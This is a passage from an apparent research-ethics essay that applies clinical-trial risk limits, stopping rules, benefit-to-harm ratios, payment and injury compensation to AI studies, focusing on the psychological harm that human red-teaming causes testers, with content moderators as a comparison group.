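
A statistician who wanted to be 95% sure before concluding that the study exceeds the 1% limit would wait for the fifth harm. But the burden of proof should be on the sponsor, who claims that the study is safe enough, and not on the participants, who gain nothing from it. Stopping at the second harm seems better. It would end 94% of studies whose true risk is 3% and only 4% of those whose risk is 0.2%. It would also end nearly half of the studies whose risk is exactly 1%. Science would lose some research that way, but of the studies within the limit, these have the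 weakest case for continuing. The reviewers should exclude a harm from the count only if they can show that the study didn't cause it.

A study should have a separate rule for deaths and end if it causes even one. If each of 150 participants has a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, the chance of any death is only 1.5%, so a single death caused by the study is strong evidence that the estimated risk was too low.

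None of this protects anyone if all 150 people go through the study in the same week. Researchers can start with ten people, wait until the follow-up period is over, then take 40 more, and only then take the remaining 100. This takes longer, which sponsors in a hurry will dislike. Even if all 150 finish without a serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the risk, so the sponsor of the next study can't cite this one alone as proof that the risk is below 1%.

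### People who join study after study

Many healthy volunteers in drug trials join more than one study, which none of the calculations so far takes into account. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* (Fisher and Walker, 2019) describes people with few other ways to earn a stable income who enrol in one trial after another for $100 to $300 a day. Some treat it as a full-time job. Little is known about how this affects them over time, and Fisher and Walker argue that committees cannot account for it while they assess each study's risk separately.

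Risk accumulates across the studies one person joins in the same way as it does across the people in a group. Someone who joins ten studies, each with a 1% risk of serious harm, has a 9.6% chance of being seriously harmed at least once. Ten committees may each have approved one of those studies because it met the limit, without seeing the person's total risk.

Even that may be too low. The formula assumes that earlier studies don't affect a tester's risk in later ones, but a second month of disturbing material may be worse than the first for someone who hasn't recovered. It may also be easier for someone who has got used to it. Researchers could find out by following the same testers across several studies, including those who quit.

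Legal limits on taking part in studies help only partly. According to *Ethical Analysis of Egypt's Law Regulating Clinical Research*, Egypt forbids people to take part in more than one study at the same time. That prevents two experimental drugs from mixing in one body, but it wouldn't by itself stop someone from finishing one study on Friday and starting another on Monday.

The yearly limit proposed in the last section would catch this within one company, if the company keeps track of its testers. It fails when a contractor works for three developers, each of which requires her to keep its work secret. Developers would need a shared register that records who took part, when, and at what estimated risk, without revealing what anyone was testing. Until that register exists, a committee can at least require researchers to ask applicants what similar work they have done in the past year, and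 confidentiality agreements should let them answer. Some applicants will leave work out because they need the money, so the sponsor should offer paid work on safer tasks to anyone it turns away.

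## Weighing the remaining risk when participants gain little

A study can be below both risk limits and still be wrong to run, because its findings may not be worth the risk that remains. The committee therefore has to estimate the value of the findings and decide whether it justifies that risk. Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, points out that there is no accepted method for doing this. In the most developed test, from Rid and Wendler, reviewers ask whether a fully informed, impartial arbiter would endorse the study. Such an arbiter would presumably get the answer right, but the test doesn't include a method for reviewers to reach that answer themselves.

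### What an AI safety finding is worth

In Britain, committees using the Health Research Authority's review form judge whether a research question is "important and necessary". If the public helped to plan the study, committees can treat that as a sign that the people it is meant to help agree that it is. A diabetes researcher can consult people with diabetes, but consultation may be harder when testing an unreleased chatbot. The people who might benefit are mostly its future users, and the company may not want them to know that the chatbot exists.

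*The social value of clinical research* argues that committees should refuse studies with no anticipated social value. It also argues that committees shouldn't have to identify that value alone, because funders should assess it too, with the public taking part. When a developer pays for its own test, the committee has no separate funder to provide that second assessment.

AI findings can also go out of date quickly, since a developer may replace the model within months. Medical research has the same problem on a longer timescale. Steuwer notes that by the time Britain began its COVID-19 challenge trials, other researchers had already developed safe and effective vaccines. A committee can ask how useful the findings would be if the developer withdrew the model on the day the study ended. Knowing how often one version gives out weapon instructions would be of very little use. A better way to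 measure persuasion, or evidence that a common type of safeguard fails, could be useful for years. The committee should also ask who else is working on the question. If another team would have the answer three months later, the study's benefit is only the harm it prevents in those three months.

An unpublished result can still protect people if the company acts on it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming is performative unless an organisation tracks the problems found, fixes them, and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. But secrecy limits the benefit to users of that company's products, and may lead another developer to put its own testers through the same work. If publication would help attackers, the company could share the result privately with other developers or a government testing body, and the committee could then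 credit the study with a wider benefit.

Some studies mainly serve the company that pays for them. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* describes how chemical companies in the 1990s paid healthy volunteers to swallow a pesticide, hoping to persuade regulators to relax the limits on residues in food. The article condemns this and holds privately funded research to the same standard as public research. An AI company might want a study that shows its chatbot to be slightly less manipulative than a rival's. Profit doesn't disqualify a study, since vaccine makers also profit, but the committee should not count the company's gains when it weighs the study's benefits against its risks.

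### How much benefit is enough

Steel proposes dividing the total expected harm to participants by the total expected benefit to everyone else. Each total is the probability of the harm or benefit to each person multiplied by its magnitude, summed over everyone in the group. The study is proportionate if the ratio is 1 or less, meaning the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm. Steel assumes that the participants are informed adults and that a separate ceiling limits the risk to each of them. Under those conditions, he thinks, demanding a lower ratio would override the volunteers' choice and leave other people worse off.

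He also thinks committees shouldn't reject a worthwhile study just because a better one is possible. A volunteer with a family history of dementia may prefer a dementia study to a heart study that would do more good for the same risk. A committee that turned down the dementia study couldn't transfer that study's budget to the heart study, but a large funder could.

*The Ethics of Controlled Human Infection Model Studies for Mitigating Pandemic Risks* (Williams, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) sets a much higher standard for challenge trials. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues quote the paper's ratios of expected benefit to expected harm as 1:1 for a low-risk study, 100:1 for medium risk, and 1,000:1 for a risk that is high but below 1%. Above 1%, the ratio is 1,000 × *x*² to 1, where *x* is the risk divided by 1%. At a 10% risk of death, *x* is 10 and the ratio is 100,000:1.

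Suppose an AI study has 150 participants, each with a 0.5% risk of serious harm. The expected number of harms is 150 × 0.005, or 0.75. The table shows how many comparable harms the study would have to avert, and what would happen at higher levels of risk.

| Risk to each participant | Benefit to harm | Expected harms among 150 people | Harms the study must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, if classed as low | 1:1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
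| 0.5%, if classed as medium | 100:1 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.5%, if classed as high | 1,000:1 | 0.75 | 750 |
| 1% | 1,000:1 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| 2% | 4,000:1 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 100,000:1 | 15 | 1,500,000 |

Above 1%, the required ratio of benefits to expected harms rises with the square of the risk. The expected harms also rise with the risk, so the required benefit rises with its cube. A committee with a 1% ceiling doesn't need this rule and only has to choose between 1:1, 100:1 and 1,000:1, which are the most arbitrary of the ratios.

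A risk of 0.5% is hard to call low, because it is more than twice the rate of serious adverse events in the average challenge trial. The study must avert 75 harms if the risk is classed as medium and 750 if it is classed as high. Williams and colleagues illustrate their formula with a risk of death, which is a reason to class a 0.5% risk of mostly non-fatal illness as medium.

Because the required benefit jumps between risk categories, sponsors can also lower it by rearranging a study. Suppose the 150 people work for four weeks each, and the risk is proportional to the time worked. The sponsor could instead recruit 600 people for one week each, at a risk of 0.125% per person. The expected number of harms would still be 0.75, but if the committee classed the new risk as low, the study would have to avert only 0.75 harms instead of 75. Spreading a risk among more people is fairer, but probably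 not by enough to justify requiring a hundredth of the benefit.

Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report that the people who proposed the ratios offer them as a starting point for discussion and would adjust them for volunteers' enthusiasm and for uncertainty in the estimates. 1Day Sooner, which commissioned the work, campaigns for challenge trials and had no obvious reason to want the standard set too high. Still, it isn't clear why the benefit should be 100 times the harm. The chance that a study finds nothing can't be the reason, because the expected benefit already accounts for it.

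The best justification for a ratio of 100:1 is that a sponsor may greatly overestimate the benefit. The estimate usually depends on how many people the problem affects, how much a solution would help them, and how likely the company is to adopt it. If each of these is five times too high, the benefit is overstated by a factor of 125, so 100:1 is reasonable when all three are guesses. If independent evidence supports them, the committee could accept a ratio closer to Steel's. On this view, the ratio should depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the risk to participants.

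Working backwards from the required benefit often helps. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and fixing a fault would spare 1 in 100,000 of them a serious psychiatric illness. If the study finds the fault and the company fixes it, 100 people avoid the illness. For the study of 150 people, a 1:1 ratio requires at least a 0.75% chance of this happening, and a 100:1 ratio requires at least a 75% chance. The study could not meet a 1,000:1 ratio even if success were certain. The committee may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 75% than to put a value on the study directly.

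Even at 1,000:1, the study would pass if it had a one in a million chance of saving 8 billion lives, because its expected benefit would be 8,000 lives. Steel accepts that studies that could benefit enormous numbers of people can be proportionate even when they are very unlikely to succeed. Steuwer's objection to such long shots, described earlier, applies when the risk to participants is high. A committee can avoid relying on long shots by counting a benefit only if the sponsor can describe each step from the finding to the people it would help, and give evidence for each probability.

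### Less risky ways to learn the same thing

The committee also has to check whether researchers could answer the question without exposing people to the risk. *The Future of Flu*, a review of influenza challenge trials, argues that researchers shouldn't infect people if animal or laboratory methods could provide the answer. For AI studies, the main alternatives are automated red-teaming, in which software generates attacks and scores the model's replies, and simulated participants, in which a language model plays the part of a person.

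An alternative that misses many faults can still change the decision, because the committee should count only the benefit that the human study adds. If software would find 80 of the 100 faults that human testers would find, the benefit of using people is finding the other 20.

Majumdar and colleagues think that companies could automate much of what they now call red-teaming, and note that the work can harm testers psychologically. But they argue that testing a model in isolation misses problems that arise when people use it as part of a larger product, and that most testing is limited to English. They support this with arguments rather than experiments, so they don't measure how much automated tests would miss. Some of the gaps can be filled without anyone reading abusive text. For example, they want teams to ask at the design stage how users might come to rely on a system too much, which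 a few people with varied expertise can discuss in a meeting.

The evidence on simulated participants is more specific and mostly discouraging. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models to try to reproduce an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers covered five subjects and varied in how confident they sounded. When a mathematics answer sounded unsure, people relied on it 14.6% of the time. One model did so 83.3% of the time, and another never relied on any answer. The most accurate model was wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also predicted how reliance varied across the five subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed no variation.

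All of those models date from 2024, and today's best might do better. The same caution applies to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), which compared 30 people with simulations by GPT-4o, another 2024 model, and found hints of bias and a lack of depth. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete tasks with an AI agent, and concluded that simulated users were unreliable substitutes for them. But Wang and Hu cite research in which models drawing on interviews with real people reproduced some survey answers and experimental results. A sponsor who wants to rely on simulation, or a committee that wants to insist on it, needs evidence from a similar task.

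*Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) recommends simulation for early design decisions, before researchers pay for a study with people. In a persuasion study, simulation could reveal confusing instructions or a survey that doesn't record answers. Using it to choose which chatbot versions to test on people is riskier, because it may rule out the version that would affect them most. Simulated participants also can't become ill, so a study of how red-teaming affects testers will need some human testers, starting with a small group.

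### Whether riskier studies should pay more

Committees don't count payment as a benefit, but the philosopher Alan Wertheimer questioned this. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* recounts his argument that we let people fish for lobsters, a dangerous job with little social value, because they think the money is worth it. He saw no reason to treat research differently. The article replies that dangerous jobs also need a social purpose beyond ordinary consumer preferences, a standard that is hard for lobster fishing to meet. Even if a large enough fee leaves a participant better off overall, counting it as a benefit would let sponsors win approval by paying participants more instead of making their studies safer.

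Once the committee has found a study acceptable without counting the fee as a benefit, it can ask whether the fee is fair. Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, propose paying an unskilled worker's hourly wage, with additions for pain and for risk. They suggest two ways to price the risk. The first is to copy hazard pay, which adds 4% to 25% to the basic wage of American government employees who do dangerous or very unpleasant work. The second is to use the value of a statistical life, which governments derive from how people trade money against small risks of death. With the American figure of $9.6 million, the payment would be $96 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and $960 for a risk at the 1 in 10,000 ceiling.

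In *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment*, Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020) reply that paying for risk departs from most guidelines but might make only a small difference to what participants in currently accepted trials receive. The difference would be larger in the AI example. American transport officials value an injury as a fraction of a statistical life, depending on its severity. If we value a serious psychiatric illness at a tenth, purely as an illustration, a 0.5% risk of one is worth $4,800 per participant, or $720,000 for all 150. Paying for risk would therefore give the sponsor a reason to reduce it, since it would save $576,000 if it could lower the risk to 0.1%. Someone independent should estimate the risk, because the sponsor would save just as much by understating it.

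The usual objection to high fees is undue inducement, where money distorts people's judgment and leads them to accept something against their interests. Grimwade and colleagues cite the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel's reply that a committee should already have refused any study with unreasonable risks, and that a study reasonable to join for nothing is also reasonable to join for a lot of money. They also cite studies that did not find that payment distorts how people perceive risk, including some in which people offered more money examined the risks more carefully. Grimwade and colleagues are more worried about exploitation, where a sponsor takes unfair advantage of people by paying them too little. In the 25 challenge trials for which they obtained figures, pay ranged from nothing to £30 an hour.

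Emanuel's reply assumes that participants face the risk the committee approved. A high fee can expose them to more by tempting them to hide a condition that would exclude them. Physical tests can detect some of these conditions in a challenge trial, but they can't detect a red-teamer's history of trauma. The sponsor can reduce the temptation by paying everyone for the screening, including those it turns away. It should also pay by the hour, as Grimwade and colleagues recommend, so that people can leave without losing what they have earned. A large bonus for finishing would encourage distressed testers to continue.

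Różyńska accepts that payment may rise with risk but wants a strict maximum on the risk, whatever the payment. A committee can apply both rules by approving the risk before it considers the fee.

#### Compensation for injury

Payment for risk goes to every participant, and the great majority come to no harm, so it can't replace compensation for those who are harmed. Grimwade and colleagues would provide both, and favour no-fault compensation, which injured participants can claim without proving that anyone was negligent. This matters in AI studies because a tester can become ill even if the company has followed every safeguard.

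A participant who becomes ill may have to show that the study caused her illness, which is difficult when symptoms appear months later and she has had other troubles since. The sponsor knows more about what she read and can better afford an expert. It would be fairer to presume that the study caused the illness if the researchers listed that kind of illness in advance and it appears during follow-up, unless independent reviewers can show otherwise. The cover should pay for treatment and lost earnings, and should apply to contractors as well as employees.

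The sponsor also needs to set aside enough money. In the study of 150 people, the expected number of serious harms is 0.75, but there is a 53% chance of at least one and a 17% chance of two or more. A fund based on that expected number could run out while paying for the first case.

### What weight public views deserve

Grimwade and colleagues surveyed 264 members of the British public and 36 experts on challenge trials. Respondents read about imaginary trials with risks of death or serious side effects from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000, and rated how strongly they agreed that someone should be allowed to join. The public was more averse to risk than the experts at every level. The public also favoured higher payments than the experts did, and 92% agreed that payment should reflect risk, with extra compensation for actual harm, compared with 28% of the experts. Most of the public worried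 that large sums could impair people's judgment but still supported payment for risk.

The experts knew more about the safety of these trials, and the public may have been reacting to the strange idea of infecting someone on purpose. But the experts had registered for a conference on challenge trials, and some had run trials and might have had to find the extra money. The survey doesn't settle where a ceiling should be, because Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find no clear maximum in the public's answers and the highest risk in the survey was only a tenth of Resnik's 1%.

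Opinion polls can also leave a committee with contradictory guidance. *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies* surveyed 612 people in Singapore, and 88% said it was up to individuals to decide whether the risks of a coronavirus challenge trial were acceptable to them. But 79% trusted ethics committees to decide whether the trial should take place, so about two thirds or more must have agreed with both. Some may have meant that individuals should choose among studies that a committee has approved, but we can't tell that from a poll.

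Deliberation can, because people hear evidence, question each other and explain their answers. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which one of them helped to develop. Researchers collect the views of the public and experts, examine them for bias, and then look for policies that both the remaining views and the main ethical theories support. Whoever examines the views for bias has a lot of power. An expert who supports a study could dismiss the public's caution as a bias against the unfamiliar, so people should have a chance to respond when their views are examined.

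Public views should count for little on factual questions, such as how likely a tester is to become ill, but for much more on how to weigh one person's illness against another's, because ethics committees have no special expertise in that. A panel could include chatbot users, former testers and people who have had the illnesses in question. After hearing the evidence, they could consider a study in which 1 tester in 200 is likely to become seriously ill, and say how many users the study would have to spare the same illness to be acceptable. Their answer would be a better basis for a ratio than three round numbers.

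Deliberation takes time and money, so it makes sense to hold it once for each type of study and let committees apply the result. Deliberation shouldn't give the public a veto over every study that sounds unpleasant. But if most former testers who hear the details think no sensible person would take the job, the committee should refuse the study, even if the ratio is favourable and many people have applied.

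## Applying the ceiling to red-teaming

The main danger for red-teamers is psychiatric illness, which counts towards Resnik's 1% limit on serious harm when it is severe. To apply that limit, a committee needs to know how many testers fall seriously ill. Few researchers have tried to measure this, so part of the estimate has to come from data on content moderators, who remove violent, abusive and illegal material from online platforms.

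### How the work can hurt testers

A tester tries to draw out harmful output, judges how harmful the result is, records it and starts again. Some people take part once and others do it as a career. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods. Only 38 relied on people, and the rest were automated. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

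The most obvious danger is the material participants see. People who repeatedly see details of other people's suffering can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, constant alertness and avoidance of reminders. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses accepts pictures and video as a possible cause if someone views them for work. A generated picture shows something that never happened, so a doctor might doubt whether it qualifies. The sponsor's injury cover should therefore include any psychiatric illness the work causes, whether or not a doctor calls it PTSD.

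Testers also have to play a part. A red-teamer may have to think like a violent racist and help to write racist text, whereas a moderator judges what strangers have already posted. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and compare it with acting. They cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors had nightmares about their characters' traumas.

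Playing such a part may cause moral injury, which is guilt or shame that comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs. A tester who gets a model to praise a massacre harms nobody, but she may be disturbed by how good she is at it.

Pendse and colleagues support this idea with research from other settings. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text. These parallels make moral injury in red-teamers plausible, but they are weak evidence of how common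 it is, because the veterans had killed real people and the volunteers' stress was a reaction during the experiment.

### What one session did to 20 people

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, where many people look down on these universities and those who attend them. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot express that prejudice, and together they succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

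Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The average rating rose by about 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes (Cohen's *d* ≈ 1.08). If those changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people would finish more distressed than they began. Negative feelings rose by nearly as much (*d* ≈ 1.0). Participants also became more conscious of stigma (*d* ≈ 0.71) and viewed their group less favorably (*d* ≈ 0.47), though their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly.

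Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. One stopped contesting the insults and accepted them. Several participants thought the insults reflected what other people secretly believed, because the model had learned from what society writes. This made the insults harder to dismiss than a single stranger's opinion.

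The participants also found the work worthwhile. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. They felt they were protecting other people like themselves, and some were proud of their skill. A committee shouldn't treat this enthusiasm as evidence that the work is safe, because the same group's distress had risen sharply.

Nobody reported lasting distress, but Kim and colleagues did not measure distress again after the session. They offered contact details for free counselling for one week, which would miss anyone who became ill a month later. They also had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the insults from the effect of doing a demanding task while being observed.

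### People who test models for a living

Professional testers have described more persistent problems. Alice Qian Zhang and colleagues interviewed workers who handle harmful AI content, including red-teamers. According to Pendse and colleagues, these workers reported moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. One described the job as "scarring their brain for money", and the workers felt worse about themselves the better they were at red-teaming.

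In 2022, Anthropic measured its red-teamers' well-being in several ways, and Pendse and colleagues report that the red-teamers felt positively about the task. This doesn't contradict Zhang's interviews, because the Korean study shows that people can value a task that upsets them. Neither Anthropic's measures nor Zhang's interviews give a rate of serious illness, so a committee can't use them to show that a study's risk is above or below 1%.

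Working conditions vary too. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, and testers comforted one another or kept quiet. One team consisted of four part-time interns. A woman on another team said managers had gradually replaced men with women to test generated pornography. Uncomfortable men had left or moved to other work, and managers thought women were less likely to quit.

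Some of Ren and colleagues' interviews also bear on proportionality. One tester's boss hinted during an exercise that the team should let the company's defenders win, because that would avoid trouble later. Leaders at another company ordered testers to stop their attacks after the testers found a flaw that the defenders couldn't fix. A company's promise to fix what testers find may therefore not be enough, and a committee should ask to see what the company fixed after its last exercise.

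### Content moderators as a comparison

Nobody has a good illness rate for red-teamers, so moderators are the natural substitute, but the figures for moderators need care. Pendse and colleagues misreport a prominent one when they write that 93.1% of moderators in a survey had moderate to severe distress. The survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024), found that 34.6% did. The 93.1% is everyone outside the 6.9% who scored in the healthy range, so it also includes people with low or mild distress.

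Even 34.6% may overstate the rate among moderators in general. Spence and colleagues recruited participants through social media and professional networks, and people hurt by the job may have been more willing to respond. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated the survey at one company, where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. Of the respondents, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress and the same share were in the healthy range. They were also younger and newer to the job than those in the earlier survey, so the higher response rate may not explain the whole difference. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

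Both surveys used questionnaires, which can pick up many people who are unhappy but not ill. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, then compared 19 American moderators with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. Trained interviewers, supervised by clinical psychologists, assessed everyone in the American groups.

| Group | Measure | Share affected |
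|---|---|---|
| 188 moderators (Spence and colleagues) | Moderate to severe distress, questionnaire | 34.6% |
| 160 moderators at one company (Spence and DeMarco) | Moderate to severe distress, questionnaire | 24.4% |
| 166 international moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | Above the PTSD cut-off, questionnaire | 25.9% |
| 19 American moderators (same study) | Above the PTSD cut-off, questionnaire | 26.3% |
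| 26 American data labellers and support staff (same study) | Above the PTSD cut-off, questionnaire | 15.4% |
| 19 American moderators (same study) | Current PTSD, clinical interview | 5.3% |
| 26 American data labellers and support staff (same study) | Current PTSD, clinical interview | 0% |

Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Even that person may not have been severely ill, since no moderator scored above 16 out of 80 in the interview. Depression looks like the larger problem. Three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers. Eleven had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the others.

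With so few people, these rates are very uncertain. One case in 19 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 26%, and three in 19 with a rate from 3% to 40%. Gauthier and colleagues also didn't assess anyone before they became a moderator, so some may have been ill already, which would make the rates overstate the harm from moderating. The sample didn't include people who had left because they were ill, which would make the rates too low.

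#### Accepted risk or scandal

The moderators' risk, like any comparator, can help to justify a study only if society has good reason to accept it, and the evidence suggests that it does not. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports that companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with PTSD. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the job. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues in Barcelona describe a clinical case of PTSD linked to the work.

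A company may settle a claim without being at fault, and a single court case or patient can't show how common the illness is. Moderation also lacks the open scrutiny that makes kidney donation a good comparator. Many moderators have signed confidentiality agreements, and many work for contractors that provide poor health cover. A committee can treat moderators' illness rate, like loggers' death rate, as a reason against a study, but can't use it to justify approving one.

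Other jobs would make fairer comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues name emergency call handlers, paramedics and journalists as people exposed to trauma indirectly, and Pendse and colleagues add conflict photographers. Call handlers are perhaps the closest match, because they hear terrible things from a safe place and have to respond. But they can send help, which may protect them from the sense of futility that some testers describe. Paramedics are a looser match, because they also touch the injured and may be in danger themselves. Conflict photographers, like testers, have to document what they see, but some have been shot at.

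Police officers who investigate child abuse are another possible basis for the limit. Spence and colleagues cite research in which a quarter of officers handling child abuse material scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety. In their own survey, 53% of moderators scored in the clinical range for general distress. The two questionnaires measured different things, so the gap is only suggestive. To set a limit from any of these jobs, a committee would need diagnoses from clinical interviews, preferably with the same recruits before they start and a year later. Without those diagnoses, it should keep to the 1% limit.

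### Checking two studies against the limit

#### A single session

Five of the 20 participants in Kim and colleagues' study had worrying short-term reactions. That is 25%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The consent form for a similar study should therefore say that about a quarter of participants, and possibly as many as half, may have a worrying short-term reaction.

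None of those reactions was a serious harm. Most would be level 2 on the severity scale, or level 3 if they had gone on for a couple of weeks. They don't count towards the 1% limit, but they do count in judging proportionality. The committee would ask whether 52 examples of prejudiced output, and what the researchers learned about the testers, were worth upsetting about five people.

Lasting harm is harder to rule out. Even if none of the 20 participants suffered any, the true risk could be as high as about 14%, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. That figure assumes that anyone who became ill would have told the researchers. On its own, the study is far too small to show that the risk is below 1%.

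The moderators' data can help estimate the risk of a red-teaming session. The American moderators spent an average of 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing material and had been in the job for at least three months. Three months at that rate is about 300 hours, or 400 times the length of a 45-minute session. If three months of moderation made 20% of people ill, and the risk were proportional to the hours, one session would make about 0.05% of people ill. For the risk to reach 1%, insults about a tester's own group would have to be about twenty times as harmful per hour as a moderator's usual material.

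Risk may not be proportional to hours, since a single picture can stay with someone for years. But these participants were reading text about universities, and the researchers had screened out the applicants who seemed most at risk. A committee could reasonably conclude that the risk of serious harm was below 1% and approve a similar study, provided the researchers contact everyone again after one month and after three months. It shouldn't accept the Korean result as evidence that a longer study, or one with images of torture, is safe.

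#### Four weeks of professional testing

Suppose a developer wants contractors to test a model for violent and sexual content for four working weeks. The committee can use the moderators' rates as a stand-in for the contractors' and apply the conversion formula from the section on dangerous occupations. If a year of this work gives 5.3% of people PTSD and 15.8% a mood disorder, four weeks would give about 0.4% PTSD and about 1.3% a mood disorder.

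The true figures could be much higher or lower. If 26% of people, the top of the range for the American moderators, developed PTSD in a year, the risk over four weeks would be 2.3%. If the 5.3% had built up over just three months, the four-week risk would be about 1.7%. On the other hand, some moderators may have been ill before they took the job, and some of the illness may have been too mild to count as serious harm.

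The sponsor therefore can't show that the full four weeks would be within the limit, so the committee shouldn't approve them all at the outset. It could instead approve the work in stages, as described earlier, with follow-up after each. Follow-up can last a long time if the sponsor plans for it. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators on a support programme for 18 months.

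How researchers detect illness matters as much as the schedule. The stopping rule proposed earlier ends a study of 150 people at the second serious harm. About 15% of the data labellers and support staff, who did no moderation, scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, so a group of 150 such people would produce about 23 apparent cases. A rule based on the questionnaire alone would halt almost any study. Researchers should use the questionnaire to decide whom to interview, and count towards the stopping rule only the cases that an independent clinician confirms and judges to be severe.

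No red-teaming study is likely to be large enough to show whether the risk of suicide is below the 1 in 10,000 ceiling. The sponsor should ask participants about suicidal thoughts before and during the work, and have a clinician on call who can act on the answers.

### Which safeguards are worth requiring

Kim and colleagues used nearly every safeguard a committee might think of. They warned applicants about the material, screened them for trauma, limited the task to 45 minutes, watched for distress and gave full pay to anyone who stopped. Afterwards they offered a guided meditation and a debriefing. They didn't test any of these safeguards separately, and they last measured distress before the meditation and debriefing, so the study can't show whether those two steps helped.

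#### Limits on exposure

Moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than monthly, in both Spence and colleagues' survey and its repeat. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours per day, but most of their participants spent about four hours or less on such material, probably because employers had already set a cap. Limiting exposure is sensible, though no study has found a safe number of hours. Two hours a day was the most common figure among the international moderators, and a committee could start with that limit.

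Researchers can also make each hour of testing easier. Some moderators shrink images or turn off the sound. Kim and colleagues cite research that found showing images in greyscale reduced the burden on moderators without impairing their judgment, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. Text can't be softened in this way, so testers who work with text need shorter sessions or more varied tasks.

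#### The right to stop

Every tester should be able to stop at any time on full pay, but a committee shouldn't rely on testers to use that right. Only one of the 20 Korean participants asked to stop early, so at least four of the five who reacted badly carried on to the end. People who believe in the work, or who enjoy being good at it, may be the last to notice that it is hurting them. Someone with clinical training and no stake in the results should watch the session and have the power to end it.

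#### Debriefing

Actors use a practice called de-roling to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could use a separate computer profile and alias for testing, then talk with other testers about how it felt. This requires few resources and suits work that involves playing a malicious part, but the case for it rests on experience in the theatre rather than on trials with red-teamers.

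The instructions at the start may matter too. Kim and colleagues defined success as getting the model to say something prejudiced, which left participants both proud and hurt. One participant failed every time and was ashamed of having invited the insults. The researchers recommend counting safe replies as achievements as well, which would also help developers, who need examples of good replies. The researchers also recommend teaching testers beforehand how models produce biased text, which might make the output seem less like society's verdict.

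#### Counselling

The evidence on counselling is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but were not significantly less distressed. Because they surveyed the moderators only once, their results can't show what effect the service had, and the most troubled people may have been the most likely to seek help.

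Worries about confidentiality were much more strongly linked to distress. Some moderators feared that counsellors would report to their employer, and others didn't want to burden a counsellor with what they had seen. The sponsor should therefore pay an outside clinic that is experienced in this kind of work and tells the company nothing about individuals. Confidentiality agreements must allow testers to describe the material to a clinician. Testers should have access to the clinic for at least as long as the follow-up lasts.

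Colleagues may help as much as professionals do. In Spence and colleagues' survey, moderators with supportive colleagues were less distressed, as were those who received feedback about how their work helped users. Once the researchers accounted for these factors and for guilt about taking breaks, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant. This is a good reason to give testers paid time to talk to each other and to tell them which faults the company has fixed because of their work, though it doesn't prove that support cancels out the harm.

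### Excluding vulnerable people

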